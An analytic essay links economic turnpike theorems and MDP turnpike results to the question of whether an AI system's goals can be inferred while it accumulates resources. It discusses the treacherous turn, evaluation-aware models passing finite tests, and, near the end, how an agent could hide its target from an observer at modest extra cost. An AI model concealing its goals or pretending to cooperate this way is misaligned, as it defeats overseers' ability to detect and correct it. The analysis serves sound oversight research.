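# Why agents with different goals can behave alike while they accumulate resources, and what that hides

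## The claim and the ideas behind it

Agents with very different goals can behave almost alike for a long time if they must all first gather the same resources. Someone who watches them during that time learns little about what each ultimately wants. The differences appear late, when the agents begin to spend what they have gathered. Economists have proved theorems about this similarity for planners who build up capital. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) make a related argument about machines that gather money, computing power or influence. The similarity matters to them because they would like to judge an AI system's goals from its behavior while the system is still weak.

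The 2020 version of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an everyday example. Suppose many people must each travel to a random point on Earth. Nearly all of them begin by driving to the nearest airport. A neighbor who follows one of the cars to the terminal learns that the driver is probably going far, since a person bound for the next town would have driven straight there, but still cannot tell whether the driver is going to Lima or Osaka. The neighbor could have predicted the drive without knowing the destination because nearly every destination calls for it, and for the same reason the drive doesn't reveal where the driver is going.

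### Goals, means and time

A final goal, or target, is what an agent wants for its own sake. The traveler's final goal is to be in Osaka, and going to the airport is only a way to get there. In a planning model, the final goal is the end state or the final reward that the planner maximizes. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He imagines an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. If he is right, an observer cannot assume that an intelligent machine wants roughly what intelligent people want.

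Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate steps, such as staying in existence or gaining resources, are worthwhile for many different final goals. Bostrom named the thesis, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published the underlying idea in 2008 under the label "basic drives". Bostrom thought the label misleading because an agent can take a convergent step without caring about it at all. For example, filing a tax return serves most people's goals because it keeps them out of trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one.

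Turner and colleagues formalize the thesis using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves among states by choosing actions and collects a reward in each state. A reward function assigns those rewards and represents the agent's goal. If all ways of giving every state a reward between 0 and 1 are equally likely, an agent stuck forever in one state gets 1/2 per step on average, while an agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers averages 2/3 in the long run. The extra 1/6 comes from having a choice. They define power using an average of this sort and prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Those symmetries arise in many environments where someone can shut the agent down.

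Whether agents with different goals behave alike also depends on how far ahead they look. An agent's discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward for each step of delay. At 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight; at 0.9, it keeps less than 0.003 percent. Turner and colleagues call agents with a factor near 1 "farsighted". In their main example, the agent stands at a fork, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left plus a little more. An agent with a discount factor of 0 looks only at its next state, so if every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, left and right are equally likely to be the better choice. A farsighted agent has reason to go right under more of the possible reward functions. Shortsighted agents with different goals may therefore show no common tendency where farsighted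 ones do.

A plan's horizon is the date or event at which someone scores the plan, or at which the agent spends its stock on its final goal. The accumulation phase is the part of the plan in which the agent builds up means without yet spending them on that goal. For the traveler, this phase is the drive to the airport, and for a person saving for retirement it may last forty years.

### The highway image

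Turnpike theory takes its name from an analogy in *Linear Programming and Economic Analysis* (1958), by the economists Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. They considered a planner who wants an economy to end up with a particular mix of capital goods. If the period is long, they argued, the planner should first steer toward the mix that grows fastest, stay near it for most of the time, and turn to the desired mix only toward the end. This holds even if nobody wants the fast-growing mix for itself. They compared that mix to a turnpike, an American toll highway. On a short trip, a driver may do best to stay on minor roads. On a long one, the driver does better to take the turnpike, even though getting to and from it adds some miles at either end.

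Some invented numbers show why the length of the trip matters so much. Suppose cars travel at 30 miles an hour on the minor roads and 60 on the turnpike, and getting on and off the turnpike adds 20 miles of minor road in all. A trip of 30 miles takes an hour by the direct route and an hour and ten minutes by the turnpike. A trip of 400 miles takes more than thirteen hours on the minor roads and less than seven and a half by the turnpike, and minor roads make up less than 5 percent of the turnpike route. At 4,000 miles they make up about 0.5 percent. The stretch in which the destination matters stays the same length as the trip gets longer. Roy Radner's theorem makes this property precise for growing economies.

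Instrumental convergence is a weaker claim than a turnpike theorem. The *Instrumental Convergence* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a book on AI risk, compares AI systems to drivers with many possible destinations who nearly all have to stop for fuel. These drivers all refuel, but on different roads, so a person who knew where each had stopped could say a good deal about where they were heading. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, similarly says that the best plans for making diamonds and paperclips would differ in detail, though both would very likely include some efficient way of moving energy and matter. A turnpike theorem implies that the two plans are close together throughout the middle, but it needs much more specific assumptions about how resources grow and what the planner gets along the way.

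### Three claims in one

The idea that resource gathering hides goals contains three claims, and each can be true or false by itself:

1. The optimal paths of agents with different final goals coincide, or nearly coincide, for most of the plan.
2. An observer therefore cannot read the goal from the path.
3. The difference shows late, and perhaps suddenly.

Whether optimal paths coincide is a mathematical question once a model is specified, and the answer varies with the model. It is easy to call a step convergent merely because it helps. The LessWrong article gives the example of a traveler who could reach San Francisco by paying $20,000 for a plane ticket. Buying it would be better than staying home, but it is a poor plan when a $400 ticket is available. Anyone who calls a step convergent therefore has to argue that no plan without the step does better. The article also allows for exceptions.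 For example, an agent with a modest task and a built-in penalty for affecting its surroundings would gather what the task requires and then stop.

An actual system also may not follow the path that is optimal in a model. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) disputes the inference that agents will pursue something because it is useful to them. Thorstad grants that superintelligent agents might value keeping their options open, as people do, but argues that this does not show they would value it strongly enough to cause a catastrophe. He also argues that no one can say what would put an agent in a better position to achieve its goals without knowing what the goals are and what would satisfy them. His critique applies more to predictions of disaster than to turnpike theorems, which specify the goals they cover, but it limits how far the theorems can be applied to AI.

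A related dispute concerns agents that fail to find the best strategy. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers an AI whose goals conflict with those of people. He assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of "flexible influence". If so, agents can gain influence in much the same way whatever they want it for. In the comments, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes and may be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they do not understand it. Two agents with the same best strategy could then behave differently because one is worse at finding it.

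The claim about observers does not follow just from agents taking nearly the same path. A careful observer may be able to add up the small differences, or may have other evidence, such as what the agent says about its plans. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen discusses several ways an agent's goals might show in the essay *ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent* (2022). A farmer who turns the earth, sows, weeds and fences out animals is clearly trying to grow crops, but this work need not show whether the farmer will eat the crops or sell them. A visitor who changes a few hundred dollars into local currency on arrival reveals more, since the visitor is probably planning small purchases nearby. Benson-Tilsen argues that the more easily an owner can exchange a resource or use it in another way, the less an observer can learn from seeing an agent acquire it. He counts money and computing power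 as fairly exchangeable, which is a problem for observers because these are the resources one would expect an AI system to gather.

The other two claims also don't imply that the difference must show late and suddenly. Agents may begin to spend on their final goals a little at a time. They may keep postponing the horizon, in which case the difference never shows, or their goals may call for similar spending even at the end. How suddenly the difference shows depends on how quickly an agent can turn general resources into what it wants. An observer who knows the horizon can watch more closely as it approaches, as the neighbor could at the departure gates, but an AI system's horizon might be an event that no outsider expects.

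### Sharing a path and imitating one

In the cases so far, the agents act alike without any deception, because the actions that are best for their separate goals happen to agree. An agent that imitates another behaves as if it had the other's goal because it would be worse off if it were recognized. A burglar among the travelers, for example, might drive to the airport with an empty suitcase so that the neighbors think he is abroad. If no neighbors were watching, the other travelers would still drive to the airport, but the burglar would have no reason to.

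Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish pretense from similar behavior that arises because different goals require the same steps, partly because the two can occur together. Benson-Tilsen begins with steps that many goals have in common and concludes that it might be easy to "covertly pursue some ultimate goal" by mostly taking such steps. An agent doing this hides its goal but hardly needs to pretend, because most of what it wants to do looks harmless anyway. It has to pretend only when the best action for its own goal differs from what a harmless agent would do.

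Bostrom's best-known scenario, the treacherous turn, relies mainly on imitation. As he described it in *Superintelligence* (2014), an AI cooperates while it is weak, then stops without warning once it is strong enough to pursue its own final goal. Cooperating may hinder that goal, but the AI does it because people could otherwise shut it down. A turnpike theorem doesn't involve observers or deception, so a proof that many goals lead along one path is not evidence that any system is pretending, and catching a system pretending would not confirm the theorem.

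### Where the pieces come from

Turner and colleagues briefly compare their idea to turnpike theory in economics. The comparison takes one sentence, in a passage that also mentions the separate evolution of flight in different animals. They do not discuss the turnpike theorems, and they study what optimal agents tend to do rather than what an onlooker can infer. Benson-Tilsen studies what an onlooker can infer, and argues from instrumental convergence.

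Computer scientists have developed a similar idea in their work on goal recognition, the task of inferring an agent's goal from its first actions. They measure how hard the task is by "worst-case distinctiveness", which *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) defines as the largest number of steps an agent can take before revealing its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) credits the measure to Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) and describes it for a pair of goals as the longest opening that plans for both can share. For two travelers going to different continents, it is the length of the drive to the airport. The measure only partly fits turnpike theory because it counts identical steps, so two plans that stayed close for decades without ever quite matching would score zero.

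Work on testing language models covers imitation. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a formal result that if a model can detect cues that it is being evaluated, a finite set of tests may not be enough to identify its underlying alignment, roughly what it is disposed to pursue. The result assumes that some candidate explanations of the model's behavior agree on every test but differ elsewhere. These explanations need not involve accumulating resources.

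No published work appears to use turnpike theorems to study what an AI system's behavior shows about its goals. We have to build that argument from these separate literatures, and it may well be weakest where it moves from one to another. Economists usually assume that the planner knows its horizon and optimizes perfectly, and we can't rely on either assumption for an AI system.

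## Growth theory: planners with different targets share a path

In 1961, the economist Roy Radner turned the highway comparison into a general theorem for planners who care only about what they own at the end. His proof relies on the mathematician John von Neumann's growth model, in which an economy mainly uses goods to make other goods.

### The von Neumann model

Von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy as a list of production processes. Each process takes one period, uses up fixed quantities of some goods and yields fixed quantities of others. A planner can run a process at any scale, and doubling the inputs always doubles the outputs (constant returns to scale). The output of one process can be the input of another, even in a loop, as when coal is used to make steel and steel is used to make the equipment that mines coal. A machine that wears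 out counts as a different good at each age. In the model, labor and natural resources never run short.

People in this economy consume only necessities, which count as inputs to production, and all remaining income goes back into production. The model therefore has no separate producers and consumers, as Peskin (2019) points out in *Notes on Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium*. It would describe a real country poorly, but it suits the present question well. A planner gains nothing from consumption along the way, so two planners with the same starting stocks can differ only in what they want at the end.

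Von Neumann asked how fast such an economy can grow if the proportions among its goods stay fixed. The slowest-growing good limits the growth of the whole economy. Suppose an economy turns 10 tractors and 10 tons of seed into 12 tractors and 11 tons of seed. It can then repeat the process at only 1.1 times the original scale, because the twelfth tractor has no seed to go with it. Some mix of goods allows the highest growth factor, and an economy that keeps this mix as it expands is on the balanced growth path, or turnpike.

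Von Neumann also proved that the fastest growth has a matching set of prices. At these prices, no process makes a profit after paying interest, the processes in use break even, and the interest factor equals the growth factor. So if the fastest possible growth is 10 percent a period, no process can raise the value of its inputs by more than 10 percent. He showed that the highest growth factor is unique, but he warned that several mixes might reach it.

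### Radner's theorem and its proof

Radner (1961), in *Prices and the Turnpike*, considered a planner with initial stocks, a fixed number of periods and a way of scoring the final stocks. A 1973 reprint, Radner's *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, summarizes the result. Under certain conditions, every best plan stays close to the balanced growth path in all but at most a fixed number of periods, however long the plan is, so the exceptions make up only a small share of a long plan.

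The proof compares two kinds of loss. A period is "off the path" when the proportions of the goods differ from the balanced mix by more than some tolerance, which we can set freely. Each such period reduces the final value by at least a fixed fraction, and these reductions compound. Getting onto the path at the start and leaving it at the end reduces the final value by a constant factor, however long the plan is. Let g be the highest growth factor, T the length of the plan, V the value of the initial stocks at von Neumann's prices, and k the number of periods off the path.

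1. Since no process can raise the value of its inputs by more than the factor g, the final stocks are worth at most gᵀV.
2. Suppose that only the balanced mix can grow in value by the full factor g. Then there is a number d, smaller than 1, such that value grows by at most the factor dg in any period off the path. One value of d works for all off-path mixes. If it did not, we could find off-path mixes with smaller and smaller losses, and these would close in on an off-path mix with no loss at all, which contradicts the supposition.
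3. A plan with k periods off the path therefore ends with stocks worth at most dᵏgᵀV. The other periods cannot make up the loss, because the calculation already lets them grow at the maximum rate.
4. The planner always has a dull alternative. It can throw away whatever does not fit the balanced mix at the start, keep the remaining bundle b, and let b grow by the factor g until the end. If doubling all the final stocks doubles the planner's score, this alternative scores gᵀu(b), where u(b) is the score of b itself. The best plan must score at least as much.
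5. As long as every good the planner wants has a positive price, the score of any final stocks is at most some constant c times their value. Putting the steps together gives gᵀu(b) ≤ c·dᵏ·gᵀ·V.

The factor gᵀ cancels from both sides, leaving dᵏ ≥ u(b)/(cV), which does not depend on the length of the plan. Because d is less than 1, dᵏ shrinks as k grows, so k cannot exceed log(cV/u(b))/log(1/d).

The dull alternative works only if the planner starts with some of every good in the balanced mix and has some use for that mix at the end. Otherwise it needs a few periods at the start to build up the missing goods, or a few at the end to turn the balanced mix into something the planner wants. These periods lower the score in step 4 by a constant factor, which raises the limit on k, but the limit still doesn't depend on T.

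The result also holds when the stocks are not scored at a fixed date. Panek (2021), in *The minimal-time growth problem and 'very strong' turnpike theorem*, applies Radner's value-loss argument to a planner who wants to reach a given set of stocks as soon as possible. The solution then determines how long the plan lasts, and the plan still follows the turnpike for almost all of that time.

### Two planners and two goods

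An invented economy with two goods makes the theorem concrete. Today's stocks x₁ and x₂ can become next period's stocks y₁ and y₂ whenever

√((y₁² + y₂²)/2) ≤ 1.1 × √(x₁x₂).

The left side is the quadratic mean of the new stocks, and the right side is 1.1 times the geometric mean of the old ones. Production needs both goods, since the geometric mean is zero if either is missing. The planner can choose the mix of outputs, but giving up all of one good yields only 41 percent more of the other. The geometric mean of two numbers never exceeds their quadratic mean, and the two means are equal only when the numbers are equal. The balanced growth path therefore consists of equal amounts of both goods, growing by 10 percent a period.

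Two planners each start with one unit of each good and have 20 periods. One wants only good 1 at the end, and the other wants only good 2. Both do best by building equal amounts of the two goods for the first 19 periods, which gives each planner about 6.12 units of each good. In the last period, each makes only the good it wants and ends with about 9.51 units of it.

No other plan does as well. The quadratic mean of the stocks starts at 1 and can grow by at most 10 percent a period, so after 20 periods it is at most 1.1²⁰, or about 6.73. A stock that consists of a single good is √2 times its quadratic mean, so it can be at most about 9.51. To reach that limit, a planner must lose nothing to the gap between the two means in any of the first 19 periods, so it must hold equal amounts of the two goods in each. The two plans are identical for those 19 periods.

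The same holds for planners with less extreme tastes. On a graph with one good on each axis, the best attainable final stocks form a quarter circle with a radius of 9.51. A planner who wants three parts of good 1 to one part of good 2 picks a different point on that arc from a planner who wants only good 1, but reaching any point on it requires the same choices in the first 19 periods. Those choices determine the arc's radius, and the planner picks a point on the arc only in the last period.

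Now suppose one of the planners drifts toward its favorite good too early. A mix can be described by its angle on the graph, where 45 degrees means equal amounts and 0 degrees means only good 1. At 20 degrees, the planner holds a little over a third as much of good 2 as of good 1. From one unit of each, it could build about 1.46 units of good 1 and 0.53 of good 2. If it went back to equal amounts in the next period, it would have 0.97 units of each, about 20 percent less than the 1.21 it would have had by keeping to equal amounts. All later growth would start from this smaller base. With one such period anywhere between the start and the horizon, the planner ends with about 7.63 units of its good.

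The value-loss argument uses this to show that a best plan, whether it lasts 20 periods or 20,000, can contain at most one period at 20 degrees or further from the path. A planner who kept equal amounts until the end would finish with 1.1ᵀ units of the good it wants. No plan can yield more than √2 times that, and each period at 20 degrees multiplies this maximum by about 0.80. After one such period, the maximum is 1.13 times what the equal-amounts plan yields, so the bound does not rule out one such period. After two, it is 0.91 times as much, so the planner would have done better to stay on the path throughout.

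The true number in this example is zero. The bound is looser because it compares the planner with someone who never turns toward the target at all. Measuring stocks by their value at fixed prices, as in the general proof, would give an even looser limit of three. The limit also depends heavily on how small a deviation counts as being off the path:

| Angle of the mix (45° is balanced) | Final value lost in one such period | Most such periods that the bound allows |
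|---|---|---|
| 20° | 19.8% | 1 |
| 30° | 6.9% | 4 |
| 40° | 0.8% | 45 |
| 44° | 0.03% | 1,137 |

A limit of 1,137 periods is the same however long the plan is, but it doesn't constrain a plan that lasts only 500. The theorem rules out large differences between planners much more effectively than small ones, because small differences worsen a plan's outcome so little.

The same arithmetic covers planners who fall short of the best plan. A planner who ends with at least 95 percent of the maximum cannot have spent even one period at 30 degrees, and can have spent at most six at 40 degrees, however long the plan. But the 5 percent shortfall is a total for the whole plan. An agent that loses 1 percent in every period has less than 37 percent of the maximum after 100 periods, and the arithmetic then no longer rules out long stretches far from the path.

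### Three kinds of turnpike theorem

Economists have used the name "turnpike theorem" for several results, and some of them have no bearing on whether planners with different targets behave alike. The economist Lionel McKenzie sorted them into three kinds, as Khan and Piazza (2009) recount in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*:

- An early turnpike theorem compares finite plans that begin with the same stocks and must end with different ones. The plans stay close together in the early periods.
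- A middle turnpike theorem allows both the initial and the final stocks to differ. The plans come together in between.
- A late turnpike theorem compares plans that begin with different stocks and have no end date. They converge in the distant future.

Early theorems address differing targets most directly, because only the target varies, as with the two planners in the example. Middle theorems also cover differing targets, but they mix the effect of the target with that of the starting point. If one of the planners had begun with 4 units of good 1 and a quarter unit of good 2, it could have had 1.1 units of each good after one period, like the other. An observer would then have seen the planners start differently, share a path for a long time and end differently.

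A late theorem shows that an economy's starting point stops mattering, but its plans never reach a final period, so it can't show that final targets are hidden. This limit matters to anyone who borrows from the literature, because "turnpike" now mostly refers to late theorems. According to Khan and Piazza, McKenzie's own handbook chapter of 1986 proves no middle theorem, and a later survey uses "turnpike property" only for convergence over an infinite future. Their dictionary entry, *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective* (2018), distinguishes the two ideas by using "classical" only for plans with a finite horizon.

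Radner's theorem limits how many periods a plan spends off the turnpike but not when they occur, so it doesn't rule out a brief excursion halfway through. Later theorems in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system over time, do restrict the timing. Trélat and Zuazua (2025), in *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond*, prove that in a standard class of problems the distance from the turnpike shrinks exponentially as one moves away from either end of the plan. If T is the length of the plan and t the time since it began, the distance is at most a constant times (e⁻ᵛᵗ + e⁻ᵛ⁽ᵀ⁻ᵗ⁾). The rate v depends on the system and on the costs along the way, but not on the starting state, the target or the horizon. A target further from the turnpike makes the constant proportionally larger.

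Similar results hold when several agents affect one another. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* (2026) studies games in which each player continuously steers its own state and incurs costs both along the way and at the end. It compares two sets of final costs over the same horizon and shows that, as the horizon grows, the solution approaches a limit that does not depend on the final costs. The result requires a condition on how the players' costs interact, so it does not extend to every competition for resources.

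### What a shared path requires

The planners in the two-good economy could turn equal stocks into anything they wanted in a single period. Suppose instead that each good could be produced only from itself, and that each planner started with money that it could spend only once, at the beginning, on either good. Each planner would spend all of it on the good it wanted. Both stocks would then grow at 10 percent a period until the horizon, but the first purchase would reveal each planner's target, because neither stock could later be converted into the other good.

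Von Neumann assumed that every process uses or produces at least a little of every good. Otherwise, he noted, the economy might "break up into disconnected parts" that could grow at different rates. In *Turnpike Theory* (1976), McKenzie derives his theorems with a notion of "reachable" stocks. Trélat and Zuazua's corresponding condition is controllability, which means that the planner can steer the system from any state to any other.

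Conversion must also be fast enough relative to the plan. A forester who wants hundred-year-old oaks at the end of a plan has to plant them at least a century earlier. The forester could still act like foresters with other targets for most of a thousand-year plan, but for at most twenty years of a 120-year plan. By contrast, people can usually turn money into something else within days. Benson-Tilsen thought this exchangeability would hide an agent's purpose, and in growth theory it is one of the conditions for a shared path. Whether today's AI agents accumulate such resources at all is a separate, empirical question.

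A shared path also requires a single best way to grow. Radner names this as one of his two most restrictive conditions. He requires that, at von Neumann's prices, only the balanced path earns the maximum return. Khan and Piazza use a simple version in their forestry model, where they assume that exactly one felling age gives the most timber per year of growth. If trees felled at 40 and at 60 years did equally well, two foresters could manage their land differently for centuries without either losing any timber.

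In the two-good economy, we can remove uniqueness by changing the production rule to y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.1 × (x₁ + x₂). The planner can now exchange the goods one for one at any time, and every mix grows by 10 percent. Step 2 of the proof fails because moving away from the chosen path loses no growth. A planner who wants good 1 can convert everything into it in any period and still end with about 13.5 units. The theory no longer predicts whether its path will resemble that of a planner who wants good 2. If each planner found the good it eventually wants even slightly more convenient to store, their paths would differ from the first period on.

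Economists have proved weaker theorems for such cases. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theorems for a Generalized Leontief Model* (1963) shows that efficient plans approach a facet, a set of processes that all break even at von Neumann's prices and that includes the balanced path. A second theorem in the paper shows convergence to the balanced path itself, but under stronger assumptions. Tsukui's *Turnpike Theorem in a Generalized Dynamic Input-Output System* (1966) shows that efficient plans lie exactly on the facet for most of the planning period if each industry has a finite number of techniques, which it can use alone or in combination. Panek has also studied a "multilane" turnpike, a bundle of equally good growth paths. Once a best plan reaches the bundle, it stays there until the end, except possibly in the last period. But these theorems show only that planners with different targets share a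 facet or bundle. If the paths within it differ widely, each planner's choice of path may reveal its target throughout the planning period.

The other condition that Radner calls most restrictive is that the planner's preferences must be homogeneous, which means that they rank mixes of goods the same way at every scale. Step 4 of the proof uses a simple form of this, in which doubling the final stocks doubles the score. A planner that needs only 5 units of good 1 and has no use for more violates this condition. In the original two-good economy, it could spend two periods of a 20-period plan at 20 degrees, or eleven periods of a 40-period plan, and still get its 5 units. The number of periods it can spend off the path grows with the length of the plan, so a modest goal with a distant deadline leaves an agent free to behave in almost any way for much of the time.

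Some versions of the theorem restrict targets further. Panek's result for planners in a hurry assumes that the largest quantity in the target is no more than a fixed multiple of the smallest, however far away the target is. His "very strong" theorem says that a plan that has reached the turnpike leaves it in the final period at the earliest, but it requires a much tighter limit. Relative to the balanced mix, the largest quantity in the target can exceed the smallest by no more than one period's growth, which is 10 percent in an economy that grows by 10 percent a period. The planners in the two-good example want completely different things and still diverge only in the last period, but only because their production rule lets them convert everything at once.

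Finally, the planners must not care about different things along the way. In Radner's theorem, they care only about the outcome at the end. Trélat and Zuazua allow a running cost, which penalizes the planner at each moment for being away from some preferred state, and their turnpike is the steady state that minimizes this cost. Planners with the same running cost but different final targets share that steady state. If their running costs differ, each generally has its own turnpike, and an observer has more time to see which one a planner is on when the horizon is long.

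## When the paths part

Someone watching an agent would most like to know when its plan may leave the turnpike. Radner's theorem doesn't specify this, but a theorem about Markov decision processes does, for agents that collect the same rewards along the way. What they want at the end can change their best actions only during a fixed number of final steps.

In the theorem, an agent gets a running reward at each step and a terminal reward that depends on the state in which it ends. Here, agents with different final goals have the same running reward but different terminal rewards. The final stretch consists of the periods just before the horizon in which the best action depends on the target.

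### The turnpike integer

In a simple example, a hall pays an agent 1 for every step it works there. One door leads to a red room and another to a blue room, and neither room pays per step. One agent gets 100 if it ends in the red room, and the other gets 100 if it ends in the blue room. Walking through a door takes one unpaid step. Both agents do best to work in the hall until the last step and then go through their own doors. After 999 steps of a 1,000-step plan, an observer could not tell which agent was which.

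Shapiro's theorem, published in 1968, relates a problem of this kind to an endless version with no terminal reward. In the endless version, each state has a long-run value, which is the largest total discounted running reward an agent can collect from there on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the hall's long-run value is 10. By the theorem, when enough steps remain, every best action in the original problem is also a best action in the endless one. The turnpike integer is the smallest number of steps that is enough. If the endless problem has only one best action in each state, all agents with that running reward take it until the final stretch begins.

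*Turnpikes and Random Walk* (Piunovskiy, 2021) gives a short proof for processes with finitely many states and actions. Let β be the discount factor, W*(s) the long-run value of state s, and Wₖ(s) the most an agent in state s can get with k steps left, including the terminal reward.

1. With no steps left, the agent gets its terminal reward, so W₀ is the terminal reward. With k + 1 steps left, it chooses the action with the highest sum of running reward and β times the expected value of Wₖ in the next state. That sum is Wₖ₊₁(s).
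2. The long-run value obeys the same rule, with W* on both sides. Each application of the rule multiplies the largest difference between the two values by at most β. If they differ by at most D at the start, they differ by at most βᵏD after k applications.
3. Call an action a mistake if it is not a best action in the endless problem. Every mistake costs something there, and since there are only finitely many, one of them costs least. Let Δ be its cost, and let k be large enough that βᵏD is less than Δ/2.
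4. Suppose that an agent with k + 1 steps left did best by making a mistake. Measured with W*, that action is worth at most W*(s) − Δ. Measuring it with Wₖ instead adds less than Δ/2, so the action is worth less than W*(s) − Δ/2.
5. But the best action is worth Wₖ₊₁(s), which is within Δ/2 of W*(s) and therefore more than W*(s) − Δ/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent's best action cannot be a mistake.

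The proof also shows that the final stretch lasts at most K steps, where K is any number for which βᴷD < Δ/2. If the largest gap between the terminal reward and the long-run value (D) is 100 and the smallest loss from a mistake (Δ) is 1, then βᴷ must be below 0.005. The smallest such K is 51 at a discount factor of 0.9, 104 at 0.95 and 528 at 0.99. More patient agents may therefore diverge earlier, because they give more weight to a distant terminal reward. The size of the gap matters much less. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds only 22 steps at a discount factor of 0.9.

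These figures are upper limits, and the true final stretch can be far shorter. In the hall, the calculation gives 51 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 101 at 0.95, but the agents part at the last step in both cases. The discount factor makes no difference there because an agent can reach its room in one step at any time.

Patience matters more when a choice is hard to reverse. Suppose an agent must choose at the start between a job that pays 1 a step and one that pays 0.9, and can never switch. It gets an extra 100 at the end if it took the worse-paid job. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent takes the worse-paid job only if the plan lasts 43 steps or fewer. The limit rises to 76 steps at 0.95 and 238 at 0.99. In longer plans, the agent takes the same job as an agent that has no use for the extra 100.

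An observer who knows the discount factor only roughly has a further problem. *Uniform Turnpike Theorems for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Lewis and Paul, 2019) proves that the turnpike integer is finite at any given discount factor but, in all but some exceptional processes, grows without limit near certain values. An agent that can take either 9 now or 10 at the next step shows how this might happen. At a discount factor of exactly 0.9, the two options are worth the same. At 0.901, waiting for the 10 is better by only 0.01, so even a faint influence from the terminal reward could change the choice. With a gap of 100, the bound is then 95 steps, and it keeps rising as the discount factor gets closer to 0.9.

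An exact tie is worse for the prediction. If the endless problem has two best actions in some state, the agent can take either under the theorem, and the terminal reward may determine which. Suppose there were two halls with equal pay, one next to the red room and the other next to the blue. Each agent could work in the hall nearest its own room from the first day, which would reveal its goal even though the theorem still held. A shared path requires a single best way to spend the waiting time, as it does in growth theory.

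The proof also relies on discounting to shrink the differences in step 2. Without it, Piunovskiy needs an extra condition, roughly that one more step must eventually be worth the same in every state. In his example of the condition failing, an agent draws on a stock and can act until the stock falls below zero. One action uses two units and gives a reward of 2. The other gives a slightly larger reward but sometimes uses three units, so it gives less reward per unit. The agent's choice depends on whether the stock is even or odd, however large it is. With an even stock, the agent takes the first action until its last step. With an odd stock, one unit would be left over at the end without adding any reward, so the agent can risk losing it and starts with the second action.

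### Differences too small to see

The turnpike integer suits agents that choose from a short list of actions, because two such agents can do exactly the same thing. An agent that can turn a wheel by any amount will usually begin with small turns long before it has to. Its path never quite matches that of an agent with another target, so it is more useful to ask when the difference becomes large enough to see.

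Trélat and Zuazua's estimate, which has one term for each end of the plan, limits how early the paths can part. If two agents start from the same state, only the term for the far end remains, so their paths differ at time t by at most C·e^(−μ(T−t)). Here T is the horizon, C depends on how far apart the targets are, and μ is the rate at which the target's influence fades going back from the horizon.

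For example, two drivers on a road each want to minimize their total penalty over a trip that ends at time T. The penalty at each moment is the square of the car's distance from the center line plus four times the square of its sideways speed. Both drivers start on the line. The first must finish on the line, and the second must finish one unit to the right of it. The first driver never leaves the line. The second driver's best distance from the line at time t is sinh(t/2)/sinh(T/2), where sinh(x) is (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. This is never more than e^(−0.5(T−t)), so C is 1 and μ is 0.5.

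If an observer can detect a distance of 0.01, the second driver's target becomes visible about 9.2 periods before the end. Those periods make up 46 percent of a 20-period plan but less than 1 percent of a 1,000-period plan. Better instruments help surprisingly little, because measurements a hundred times as precise give the observer only another 9.2 periods of notice, however long the plan is.

The penalty for changing course matters more. If the penalty for sideways movement is a hundred times the square of its speed instead of four times, μ falls to 0.1 and the same observer notices the difference 46 periods before the end. If the penalty equals the square of the speed, the observer notices only 4.6 periods before the end. An agent that can easily turn its resources to a new purpose has less reason to begin early.

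Trélat and Zuazua's proof explains the exponential form. The equations for the best path have only two families of solutions, one that shrinks over time and one that grows. On a long plan, the starting point mostly determines how much of the shrinking kind the path contains, and the target mostly determines how much of the growing kind. The growing part has to reach a given size at the horizon, so it must be tiny long before then.

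They also describe a cruder plan that is nearly optimal when the horizon is distant. The agent reaches the turnpike within one unit of time, stays exactly on it, and leaves one unit of time before the end. The extra cost does not grow with the length of the plan, but it can be large compared with the cost of changing course. On a long road, the second driver's best path has a total cost of 2. Staying exactly on the line until three periods before the end raises this to about 2.21, and waiting until the last period raises it to 4.33. An agent with a reason to hide its target could therefore shorten the observer's notice from nine periods to three by accepting a cost about 10 percent higher, but shortening it further would raise the cost much more.

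This pattern can survive chance and competition. *Turnpike Estimates and Limiting Behavior for N-Player Differential Games under Displacement Monotonicity* covers games in which random shocks constantly disturb every player. There too, the effect of the final costs on the players' best controls shrinks exponentially as the time remaining grows. The constant multiplying this exponential is larger when the players are far from the origin, so the final stretch can begin earlier for players in unusual positions. In *The turnpike theorems for Markov games*, Kolokoltsov and Yang (2012) survey theorems for random environments that limit the expected number of periods a plan spends away from the turnpike, again regardless of the plan's length. Because these theorems concern averages over chance, a single agent may still leave the usual path through bad luck, and an observer could easily mistake this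 for an early sign of its goal.

### When nothing pays along the way

All of these results need a running reward or a running cost. Without one, every plan in the endless problem gets zero reward, so every action is a best action, and the theorem about the turnpike integer implies only that the agent will choose one of its available actions. If the hall gave no reward, the agent with the red target could go to the red room at the first step, at the last step, or after a tour of the building, and get the same score.

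An agent that gathers resources only to use them at the end is in this position. If such agents behave alike, there must be another reason, and the two obvious candidates are growth and bottlenecks.

Growth made the planners in the two-good economy behave alike, because any mix other than equal amounts would have left them with less to convert at the end. Piunovskiy's proof does not cover that economy, because it assumes a finite list of states, and a stock that keeps growing soon goes beyond any such list.

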